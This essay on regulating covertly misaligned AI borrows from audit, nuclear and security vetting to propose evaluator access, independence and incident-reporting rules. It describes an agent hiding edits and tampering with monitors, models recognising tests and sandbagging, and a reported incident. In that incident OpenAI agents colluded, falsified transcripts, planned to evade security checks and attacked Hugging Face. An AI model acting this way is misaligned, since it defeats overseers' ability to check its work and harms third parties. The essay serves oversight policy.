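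The comparison with car emissions testing fails mainly because exhaust is easy to measure, while detecting covert conduct requires someone to compare the agent's account with its actions, job by job. Even for cars, ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* describes conclusive proof of a defeat device as "really difficult", partly because the investigator has to show both that the car senses its situation and that its emissions controls weaken. But an investigator with access to a car's software can at least search it for the instruction responsible, whereas a model's weights contain no such line of code.

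### Financial audit

An auditor assesses whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance". The international auditing standards and those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed US companies, both describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

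Auditors plan their work around a simple relationship:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss an existing misstatement. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% chance that the accounts are materially wrong and the audit fails to detect it. If the auditor thinks before testing that there is a 50% chance of a material misstatement, the procedures can miss at most one in ten. If the auditor assumes that there is certainly a material misstatement, they can miss at most one in twenty. Auditors seldom put exact numbers into the formula, but they use it to decide how much testing to do.

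The company's managers prepare the accounts and are responsible for them. The auditor doesn't have to prove fraud, but it needs enough evidence to support its own opinion. American securities rules forbid directors and officers to mislead the auditor. If the company withholds important records, the auditor may not assume that they were in order. It must qualify its opinion or, if the gap is serious enough, decline to give one. An AI regulator could treat missing logs the same way, so that if Larkfield had deleted three weeks of its agent's logs, it could not report a clean result for those weeks.

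The main standards on fraud are ISA 240, which is international, and the PCAOB's AS 2401. The 2025 revision of ISA 240 applies only to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so the older version still governs audits of 2026 accounts. Under both standards, auditors must exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind even if the managers have been honest in the past. According to the standards, an auditor is more likely to miss fraud than error because people who commit fraud try to hide it.

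Both standards require the auditor to presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue, unless the auditor can justify setting that presumption aside. The auditor must also assume that any company's managers might override its financial controls. The auditor therefore tests accounting entries, looks for bias in estimates and asks whether unusual transactions make business sense, however trustworthy the managers seem.

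An AI law could borrow both presumptions. Assessors would have to treat it as a real possibility that any capable model can recognize when it is being tested, even if earlier models had shown no sign of this. They would also examine every case in which an agent changed the software that monitors it, much as auditors examine entries that managers make outside the normal process.

Auditors must also make some of their procedures unpredictable. They might arrive unannounced to count stock, visit different sites from last year, or test accounts too small to attract attention. This works because a fraudster has to prepare for the audit, by forging an invoice or moving stock between warehouses. An AI agent needs no such preparation, so a surprise test is useful against it only if the test also looks like ordinary work. Unpredictability is more useful against the developer, Larkfield, which cannot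 train its agent on tasks it has never seen.

Confirmation from outside the company is more directly useful. Auditors often ask a bank for a client's balance instead of relying on the client's documents. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. That June, the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly. For Larkfield's agent, an assessor could compare the agent's summary with the list of edits from the customer's own systems.

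Audits detect little fraud, partly because they are designed to find misstatements large enough to be material. In the 1,921 cases studied in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024*, external auditors were the first to detect 3% of the frauds, while tips exposed 43%. Many of the frauds were probably too small to be material, and the figures don't measure how many people the prospect of an audit deterred. Still, a legislature that modeled its AI rules on fraud detection but relied on annual audits alone would be ignoring tips, the largest source of discoveries.

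The comparison also has a central weakness. Accounts have to balance, so a company that invents a sale must also invent the cash or a customer's debt, and the auditor can look for either. An agent that leaves an edit out of its summary need not falsify anything else. Auditors also understand the motives for fraud fairly well and know to be careful when managers' bonuses depend on profit, but nobody has a reliable list of what a model might hide. Materiality also suits money better than safety, because an auditor can ignore a misstatement of a few thousand dollars in a large company, whereas a single hidden edit might disable an important safeguard.

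### Nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators assess whether a plant's design and operation keep the risk of an accident acceptably low. In Britain, every nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce a safety case. The operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and if it is prosecuted for failing to do so, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires it to prove that it did. In the United States, an applicant for a reactor licence submits a safety analysis report, and applications for newer designs must also describe a probabilistic risk assessment and its results.

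A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Engineers often do this with a fault tree, which starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a simplified reactor loses emergency cooling if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the power supply fails once in 10,000. If these failures are independent, then:

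P(cooling fails) ≈ P(pump A fails) × P(pump B fails) + P(power fails)

= 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

Cooling therefore fails about once in 5,000 attempts. But the pumps might have the same faulty part, or a flood might reach both. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. With the power supply included, cooling then fails about once in 850 attempts. Each pump is as reliable as before, so an engineer who tested them only separately would not notice the difference.

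The failure rates for parts such as pumps come from operating records. Many plants use similar equipment, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published averages across them. Engineers have little data on rarer events, such as extreme floods, so they have to rely on models and expert judgement. They can partly check their estimates against history. American regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores, or one in about 4,000 years of operation. The comparison is crude because it mixes very different designs and regulators, but it is a reason to be wary of very low estimates.

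In the United States, information that a nuclear operator gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must be complete and accurate in all material respects. If the operator identifies information with significant implications for public safety, it must notify the commission within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers it. An AI law could adopt the requirement for complete and accurate information almost unchanged. Larkfield would then have to correct its risk assessment if it later learned that its monitors had missed a class of edits.

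Such rules depend on people being willing to look for bad news. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Juraku and Sugawara found that this governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persist while everyone follows the formal procedures. In the accident, the tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency generators at once. A fault tree can represent this kind of shared failure, but only if analysts are willing to include a large enough tsunami.

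Developers already model their safety cases on those used in the nuclear industry when they argue that a model cannot scheme or could not do serious harm. Adding a fault tree would be useful because Larkfield would have to list which safeguards must fail together before a hidden edit causes harm. A reviewer could then look for shared causes of failure, such as the agent and its monitor being versions of the same model.

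The probabilities are much harder to borrow. Suppose an automated monitor misses 5% of hidden edits and a human reviewer misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss an edit 0.5% of the time. But suppose the monitor's misses all come from urgent night-time releases, which make up 5% of the work, and tired reviewers also miss every hidden edit in those releases. An agent that hides edits at random times will then escape both checks 5% of the time, while one that hides them only in those releases will escape every time.

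A scheming model might wait to misbehave until another safeguard is down, so safeguards could fail together even if they have no technical connection. Pumps do not time their failures to coincide with repairs to other pumps. Failure records are also less reliable for AI models, because they omit any failures a model conceals. Each new model may also behave differently from the one that produced the records, whereas an engineer who replaces a pump with a similar one has a better reason to reuse the old figures.

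For these reasons, the most useful practice to borrow from nuclear safety may be building several different kinds of barrier. A containment building is meant to limit the release of radioactive material even if the engineers were wrong about the pumps. Similarly, Larkfield could keep approval rules on a system that its agent has no permission to change. The fault tree would still need an estimate of how often that barrier fails, but the estimate would depend less on the agent's goals.

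### Personnel security

Security agencies have to decide whom to trust with secrets without any direct way to measure loyalty. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court described a clearance decision as an attempt to predict whether someone might compromise sensitive information, under pressure or for other reasons. The Navy had denied Thomas Egan a clearance, partly because he had criminal convictions and had failed to disclose some of them, and he then lost his job at a submarine base. The court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not second-guess the Navy's judgement.

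Under Executive Order 12968, officials may grant an applicant access to classified information only if it is "clearly consistent" with national security. They must resolve any doubt against the applicant, so the government does not have to prove disloyalty. Investigators look into matters such as debts, criminal records and foreign contacts, and interview people who know the applicant. Refusing to cooperate or lying on the form normally counts against an applicant, whatever the true answer would have been. This is sensible, because otherwise an applicant with something to hide would do better by refusing to answer.

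The US government continues to vet people after they get a security clearance. It traditionally reinvestigated those with top-secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. It has been replacing these periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated systems regularly check criminal, financial and other records. Clearance holders must also report certain foreign travel and contacts.

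To see a particular secret, a person needs both a clearance and a reason connected to their work, known as a "need to know". For some of the most dangerous tasks, including certain work with nuclear weapons, the rules require two authorised people to be present, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. The agencies therefore do not have to rely entirely on having judged each person correctly.

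People are poor at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the experiments involved low stakes and brief statements, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well a trained investigator would do with months to check someone's story. Still, it gives little reason to expect that an interviewer would recognise a deceiver.

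Lie-detector tests have serious problems too. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a generous level of accuracy for the test. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would fail as well, and only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The report concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

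Some spies have passed polygraph tests while they were spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia, passed in 1986 and 1991. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba for about 17 years, passed in 1994. Publicly known cases cannot establish how often screening fails, but they show that passing a test is weak evidence of loyalty.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. If only one in 1,000 of the agent's sessions involves deception, most of the sessions flagged by even a fairly accurate probe will be innocent. Larkfield could still use the probe to decide which sessions a person should read, but it should not treat a flag as proof of deception or assume that an unflagged session is honest.

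Larkfield could borrow the limits on access more easily. A new agent might at first be allowed only to suggest edits, then to make ordinary edits once it has a good record, but never to change approval rules on its own. Larkfield would reconsider these permissions whenever it retrained the agent or gave it new tools. The rule that officials resolve doubt against the applicant also suits decisions about access to a sensitive system. It would be harsher if applied to decisions about releasing a system, because no one has a right to a security clearance, while a company that cannot sell its product may lose money and have legal rights to assert.

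An AI system is easier to vet than a person in some respects. Larkfield can put its agent through the same situation thousands of times, examine its internal activity and inspect the data it learned from. But vetting a new model is harder in other ways, because it has no history like the 20 years of conduct that investigators can ask an applicant's former colleagues about. Fear of prison may also deter a person from spying, and nobody knows whether anything comparable would deter a model.

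Scale is probably the greatest difference. A disloyal employee is one person with one job, whereas thousands of copies of an agent may share the same hidden objective. The two-person rule relies on the second person probably not being a spy as well. If Larkfield uses a second copy of its agent to approve the first copy's edits, it cannot assume the same of that copy.

### Duties worth borrowing

A legislature could copy several of these duties, but each depends on a way of checking claims that its original field usually already has. Regulators can measure a car's exhaust on the road, and auditors can check a company's accounts with its bank. An AI law would have to create equivalent checks before the duties were of much use.

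| Duty | Where it comes from | What it needs to work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explain any large difference between behaviour in tests and in real use | Vehicle emissions | Comparable records of both, with enough real jobs to rule out chance |
| Disclose every setting or instruction that changes the model's behaviour during tests, even if it seems harmless | Vehicle emissions | A separate search for triggers that the model learned in training and the developer does not know about |
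| Treat test recognition and tampering with monitors as risks in every assessment | Financial audit | Agreement on what evidence is enough to set the presumption aside |
| Include tests that the developer cannot predict | Financial audit | Tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary work |
| Check the agent's account against an outside record | Financial audit | Records that neither the agent nor the developer can alter |
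| Refuse to count missing logs as clean results | Financial audit | A fixed rule on which logs to keep and for how long |
| Identify safeguards that could fail together | Nuclear safety | An assumption that the model may choose the moment when they are weakest |
| Correct any safety information that turns out to be wrong | Nuclear safety | Staff who keep looking for errors after they submit the assessment |
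| Limit the agent's access and keep reviewing it | Personnel security | Controls that the agent has no permission to change |
| Require a second approval for dangerous actions | Personnel security | An approver that is not a copy of the same model |

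## Who checks the developer's assessment

Larkfield's engineers built the coding agent, wrote its tests and ran them, and the company loses money every week the release is delayed. Even if the engineers are honest, they may stop looking for problems once they get a clean result. An outside evaluator has no stake in the launch date, and it can ask for the runs Larkfield left out and add its own tests.

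Using outside evaluators does not stop an agent from concealing its goals, because it may recognise their tests as well as Larkfield's. GPT-6 Astra often seems to have recognised Apollo Research's tests. An outside check is therefore most useful when the evaluator can see how the developer trained and used the model, and does not have to rely on questioning it.

### Procedures, results and conclusions

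Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to run 400 tests before release and have a monitor read every run. A procedural audit determines whether Larkfield kept that promise. The auditor checks the dates, the logs, the version of the agent and any tests that staff abandoned. This requires little specialist knowledge of how models deceive.

An evaluator can also repeat the tests on the same 400 tasks or similar new ones. This could expose a broken monitor, careless scoring or invented results. If the evaluator finds no failures either, Larkfield probably reported its figures correctly.

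Someone still has to judge whether those figures support the conclusion that the agent is safe to sell. They don't support it if the agent's output in 380 of the 400 runs included a statement that it was probably in a test. Larkfield could pass the audit with its results confirmed exactly and still have almost no evidence of how its agent behaves when it detects no sign of a test. For covert misalignment, a regulator should care most about this judgement, and a law that requires only an "audit" may not require anyone to make it.

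### What the laws require

A developer that has signed the European Code must normally have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires these evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It may skip external evaluation only if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

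After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections are fairly strong, but the developer still appoints the evaluators for the pre-release assessment. It also chooses the criteria for selecting post-release evaluators, though it must publish those criteria.

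Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. Their value will depend on what the auditor has to decide. If Larkfield's framework requires only easy tests, an auditor who checks whether the company followed its framework could approve the company every year.

California has created a system for approving outside auditors but has not yet created any duty to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. The law directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, auditors that the agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations, taking account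 of matters such as misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. Each organisation must send the state an annual report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include what it found at any company. The agency's minimum criteria concern models "in operation", so the agency need not check whether an applicant can assess a model still in training. Developers have some incentive to volunteer for an audit, because an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

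A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Governor of California says these auditors assess compliance with state law, which is close to a procedural audit. SB 813's organisations have the wider job of assessing risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 distinguished the two jobs more clearly. It would have set up a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and separate advanced safety standards for systems that far exceeded the minimum. The final law leaves out both the commission and the two levels of standards.

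On 18 September, Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which requires the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency must complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The first annual report from a verification organisation will still not be due before May 2028, because the law gives each organisation 12 months after its designation to report.

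The order also asked whether California should require verification organisations to work inside large developers' laboratories, and whether those organisations should have to verify the frameworks and risk assessments that developers file. The state's November report recommends much of this. According to UA.News, the report proposes that licensed organisations assess large developers continuously, have sufficient access to their models and give state regulators unredacted findings. That would correct SB 813's main weakness, because Larkfield would no longer be able to decline the check or decide what the state learned from it.

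The proposals have no legal force yet. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers could not introduce new bills until 7 December, so the deadline was ambitious. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, will also move quickly. But in the statement CalMatters quotes, Becerra promises incident reporting and shutdown powers and does not mention verification. A developer should probably not assume that all the proposals will pass together.

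### What companies have promised

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory that appointed a friendly auditor and limited what the auditor could examine would face criticism at most.

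Anthropic and OpenAI had already publicly promised more. Anthropic pledged in September to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight (Aswad, 2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

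The assessors can see material that outsiders seldom see, but they have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The second point is fair, but it is also a reason for a legislature to write such standards.

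Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks it does not meet Altman's pledge. The terms he quotes also limit what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

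Suppose an engineer at Larkfield told a reviewer that her team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, and the logs for that weekend were missing. Under these terms, the reviewer could report that Larkfield had declined to confirm a statement, but could not disclose the statement itself. California's proposal for unredacted findings would let a regulator read the engineer's account even if the public could not.

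### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who can only chat with Larkfield's agent has little chance of finding a hidden objective. The following access would help, as long as Larkfield does not control it too tightly.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | How the access could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with fewer safeguards, and earlier versions from training | How well the agent can hide an edit, and when in training the tendency appeared | The version supplied differs from the one on sale in ways that Larkfield does not disclose |
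| Full chain of thought | Whether the agent mentions a test, or a reason for leaving out an edit | Larkfield supplies summaries of the reasoning |
| Internal activity | Whether the agent recognised a test without writing so | The reviewer sees only the results of Larkfield's own probes |
| Training data and grading records | Whether the graders rewarded summaries that left out broken rules | The records cover only the last stage of training |
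| Logs and incident records from internal use | Whether the agent concealed edits in real work | Larkfield picks the cases and does not let the reviewer draw a random sample |
| Staff | Which tests people abandoned, and which warnings managers dismissed | Managers choose who may talk |

The European Code's access provisions cover most of the technical items but do not expressly mention staff interviews or logs of internal use. A reviewer might obtain these under the general requirement for adequate information, but a drafter would do better to list them, because they are the items most likely to embarrass a developer.

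The reviewer's tests also have to stay out of the agent's training data. If Larkfield trains on them, a later agent may pass because it has learned those particular tasks or what this evaluator's tests look like. Larkfield could do this by accident, because evaluators often run their tests on the developer's servers. The records may be stored with customer conversations, and the developer may later train on both.

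Under the Code, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluations before release without the evaluators' express permission. After release, they may use evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the test runs without permission.

A complete ban on sharing would prevent Larkfield from correcting faults it doesn't know about. The evaluator could instead show Larkfield only some of the tasks. Suppose it writes 600 tasks and reveals 300. After Larkfield retrains the agent, the agent conceals an edit in 3 of the revealed tasks and 27 of the reserved ones. If the evaluator divided the tasks at random, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Larkfield has mostly trained its agent to pass the revealed tasks. The reserved tasks are useful only while they remain secret, so the evaluator needs a steady supply of new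 ones.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good example of judging a developer's conclusion. The reviewers started from the company's published argument that Gemini lacked the stealth or awareness to cause severe harm.

The critics' most damaging objection was to the premise that a model needs great stealth to cause severe harm. They didn't need access to Google's systems to raise it, and more stealth tests could not have answered it. An auditor who checked only whether Google had followed its procedures would have missed the problem, as would an evaluator who repeated the tests and got the same scores.

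The reviewers could not establish that Gemini lacked stealth or awareness in deployment, partly because the company had not ruled out sandbagging. A careful reader can notice that gap in a published argument, but filling it requires access to more than the text. A reviewer would need permission to train a copy of Gemini to try Taylor and colleagues' remedy for sandbagging, and would need records of real use to learn how the model behaved in deployment.

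A regulator could use a review like this even without a pass or fail verdict, because it identifies a premise the company has to defend and the evidence to request next. Apollo should be able to establish more of the facts at OpenAI, since it has training records, earlier versions of models and about six times as many person-months as the Gemini review took. Its findings are probably still months away.

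### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But the organisation may still lose next year's contract if Larkfield dislikes this year's report.

Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. This pressure can exist even when the laboratory doesn't pay the auditor, because the auditor needs access to the laboratory's systems to evaluate them.

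METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an evaluator can depend on the developer it is investigating. According to the California Senate's *In The News*, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR still reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, so the credits do not seem to have softened its findings. The choice of model is a separate concern, because models from the same family may miss the same problems.

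A developer that chooses its evaluator can also consult several privately and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose the evidence about Larkfield's agent is poor enough that any given evaluator has a 70% chance of objecting to its release. If Larkfield must accept the first evaluator's verdict, it has a 30% chance of approval. If it can consult three, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A legislature could prevent this fairly easily by requiring developers to register each evaluation with the state before it begins.

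California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. It also proposes letting the state revoke the licences of evaluators that lose their independence or expertise. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select (Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, 2026). This is slightly overstated, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests AI systems, though it has depended on companies' cooperation.

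An alternative would be the joint standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing, which would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers, as the model. Such a body could hire better specialists than most governments can. But if the companies controlled its budget, they could put the same soft pressure on it. Tests before deployment might also come too late for models used in-house.

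If the state assigned the evaluator, the evaluator would no longer need to please Larkfield but would have a reason to please the state. Officials might also assign someone who knows little about coding agents. In a sensible version, the state would choose from a list of licensed evaluators, the developer could object once by stating a conflict of interest or a security reason, and evaluators would be paid from a common fund that developers finance. Larkfield would still control the evaluator's access unless the law also gave the evaluator a right to it.

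### Cost, security and scarce expertise

Outside assessment is expensive. METR's investigation cost $400,000 in computing alone, which is less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold. Staff time would add a good deal more, especially for a project as large as Apollo's, so a law should reserve the deepest assessments for the most capable models. Developers also should not have to pay for the same work twice. SB 813 directs the agency to accept reports written for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable, so a European evaluation might meet part of California's requirements.

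Security is a more serious objection. A version of the agent without safeguards could do serious damage if stolen, and giving more outsiders access increases the risk of theft. The Code requires evaluators to have security procedures and tells developers to take precautions when they grant deeper access. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, so the model never leaves. Larkfield could abuse this objection by calling anything embarrassing a security matter. It should therefore have to give the regulator a written reason each time it refuses access, and the reviewer should identify which conclusions the refusal weakened.

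There may not be enough qualified evaluators. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, illustrates how small the field is. Its contributors include one writer who has since joined Anthropic, one who works at Transluce and one who is now at the California agency that receives developers' reports, as well as an adviser now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them behaved improperly. But an evaluator who may later apply for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be tactful when assessing its models, no matter who pays for the evaluation.

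A shortage of qualified evaluators would also make the Code's exception more important, because a developer that cannot find one may proceed without an evaluator. Regulators can have ordinary auditors check dates, logs and abandoned tests, so that specialists have time to examine the developer's argument and design new tests. Strict licensing could make the shortage worse at first, so California may have to choose between delaying the duty and accepting some less experienced evaluators. For the first year or two, it would be reasonable to let these evaluators do procedural audits, but not to let them decide alone whether a model is hiding something.

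## When covert behaviour must be reported

Outside evaluators can examine a model thoroughly and still miss behaviour that appears only once thousands of people use it. Incident reports give the developer and the regulator a chance to correct a mistaken assessment.

Suppose Larkfield finds no hidden edits in 1,000 test runs of its coding agent and claims that the agent hides an edit in at most 0.3% of similar tasks. Customers then run 10,000 such tasks and find 45 hidden edits, a rate of 0.45%, or higher if they missed any. Larkfield has to revise its claim, even if it does not know whether its tests were unrealistic or its monitors were weak.

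A single incident can refute an assumption, even though it is weak evidence of how often such incidents occur. If Larkfield's safety case depends on the agent being unable to change an approval rule, one change by the agent invalidates it. A regulator that receives reports from several developers may also notice a pattern in incidents that each developer thought were isolated. LawAI adds that real incidents can settle disagreements about risk that argument has not.

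### Triggers, deadlines and contents

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's archive lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
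- deception by a model against its developer, under the narrow conditions of the deception clause

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule provides limited advance warning because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened.

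The report can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, and LawAI points out that nothing in the Act lets the office demand a technical investigation. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without names.

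New York's RAISE Act also uses the term "critical safety incident" but has a shorter deadline than California's. When Governor Hochul signed the original version, her office described the deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. Illinois's SB 315 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, under its own definition, so a report written for California may not satisfy all three states.

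In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code also calls for far more information than California does, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related near misses.

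### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software using a specified flaw. OpenAI had removed some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

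Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about something else they had done, and publicly disclosed their involvement the next day.

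Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that group. The agents turned to cheating, and tried to falsify the record of their actions because they believed an automated scorer would read it and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small experiments. OpenAI maintains in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means only that the agents never rewrote earlier entries, which the outside investigators did not find either.

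OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read transcripts, so the one the agents feared did not exist. The agents also often reasoned about evading automated security checks at both companies. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to fool people, such as an agent giving a malicious code change a harmless description. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but none tried to alert a person. One agent's justification for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it".

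Nobody has settled why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they wanted solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed to have this as their main motive, and about 30 seemed to want solutions or other agents' work. But an AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

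None of these accounts describes an agent that aimed to do damage for its own sake. The difference between them still matters to an assessor, because stealing answers invalidates one test, while an agent that studies how to fool a scorer may invalidate others too.

The incident also prompted OpenAI to review its training records. It found that training had rewarded agents for similar behaviour, including one that copied a hidden reference program it was supposed to recreate. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had probed their surroundings without permission increasingly often as training went on. OpenAI could have looked for this behaviour earlier, but it learned what to look for only after the attack on another company.

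### Whether SB 53 required a report

The deception clause is the only one of SB 53's four categories that could cover the attack, since nobody died or was injured and no published evidence suggests damage near a billion dollars.

The clause applies only to models above the Act's compute threshold. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would know whether the model passed the threshold, but LawAI notes that public data do not confirm that it did.

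The agents plainly used deceptive techniques, but it is less clear that they used them against OpenAI to subvert its "controls or monitoring". OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and is not a control, and that the agents could not have subverted checks that were not in place. The clause better fits the agents' efforts to get past the security checks that OpenAI did have.

The exclusion for tests probably does not help OpenAI, which designed this one to elicit hacking, not deception.

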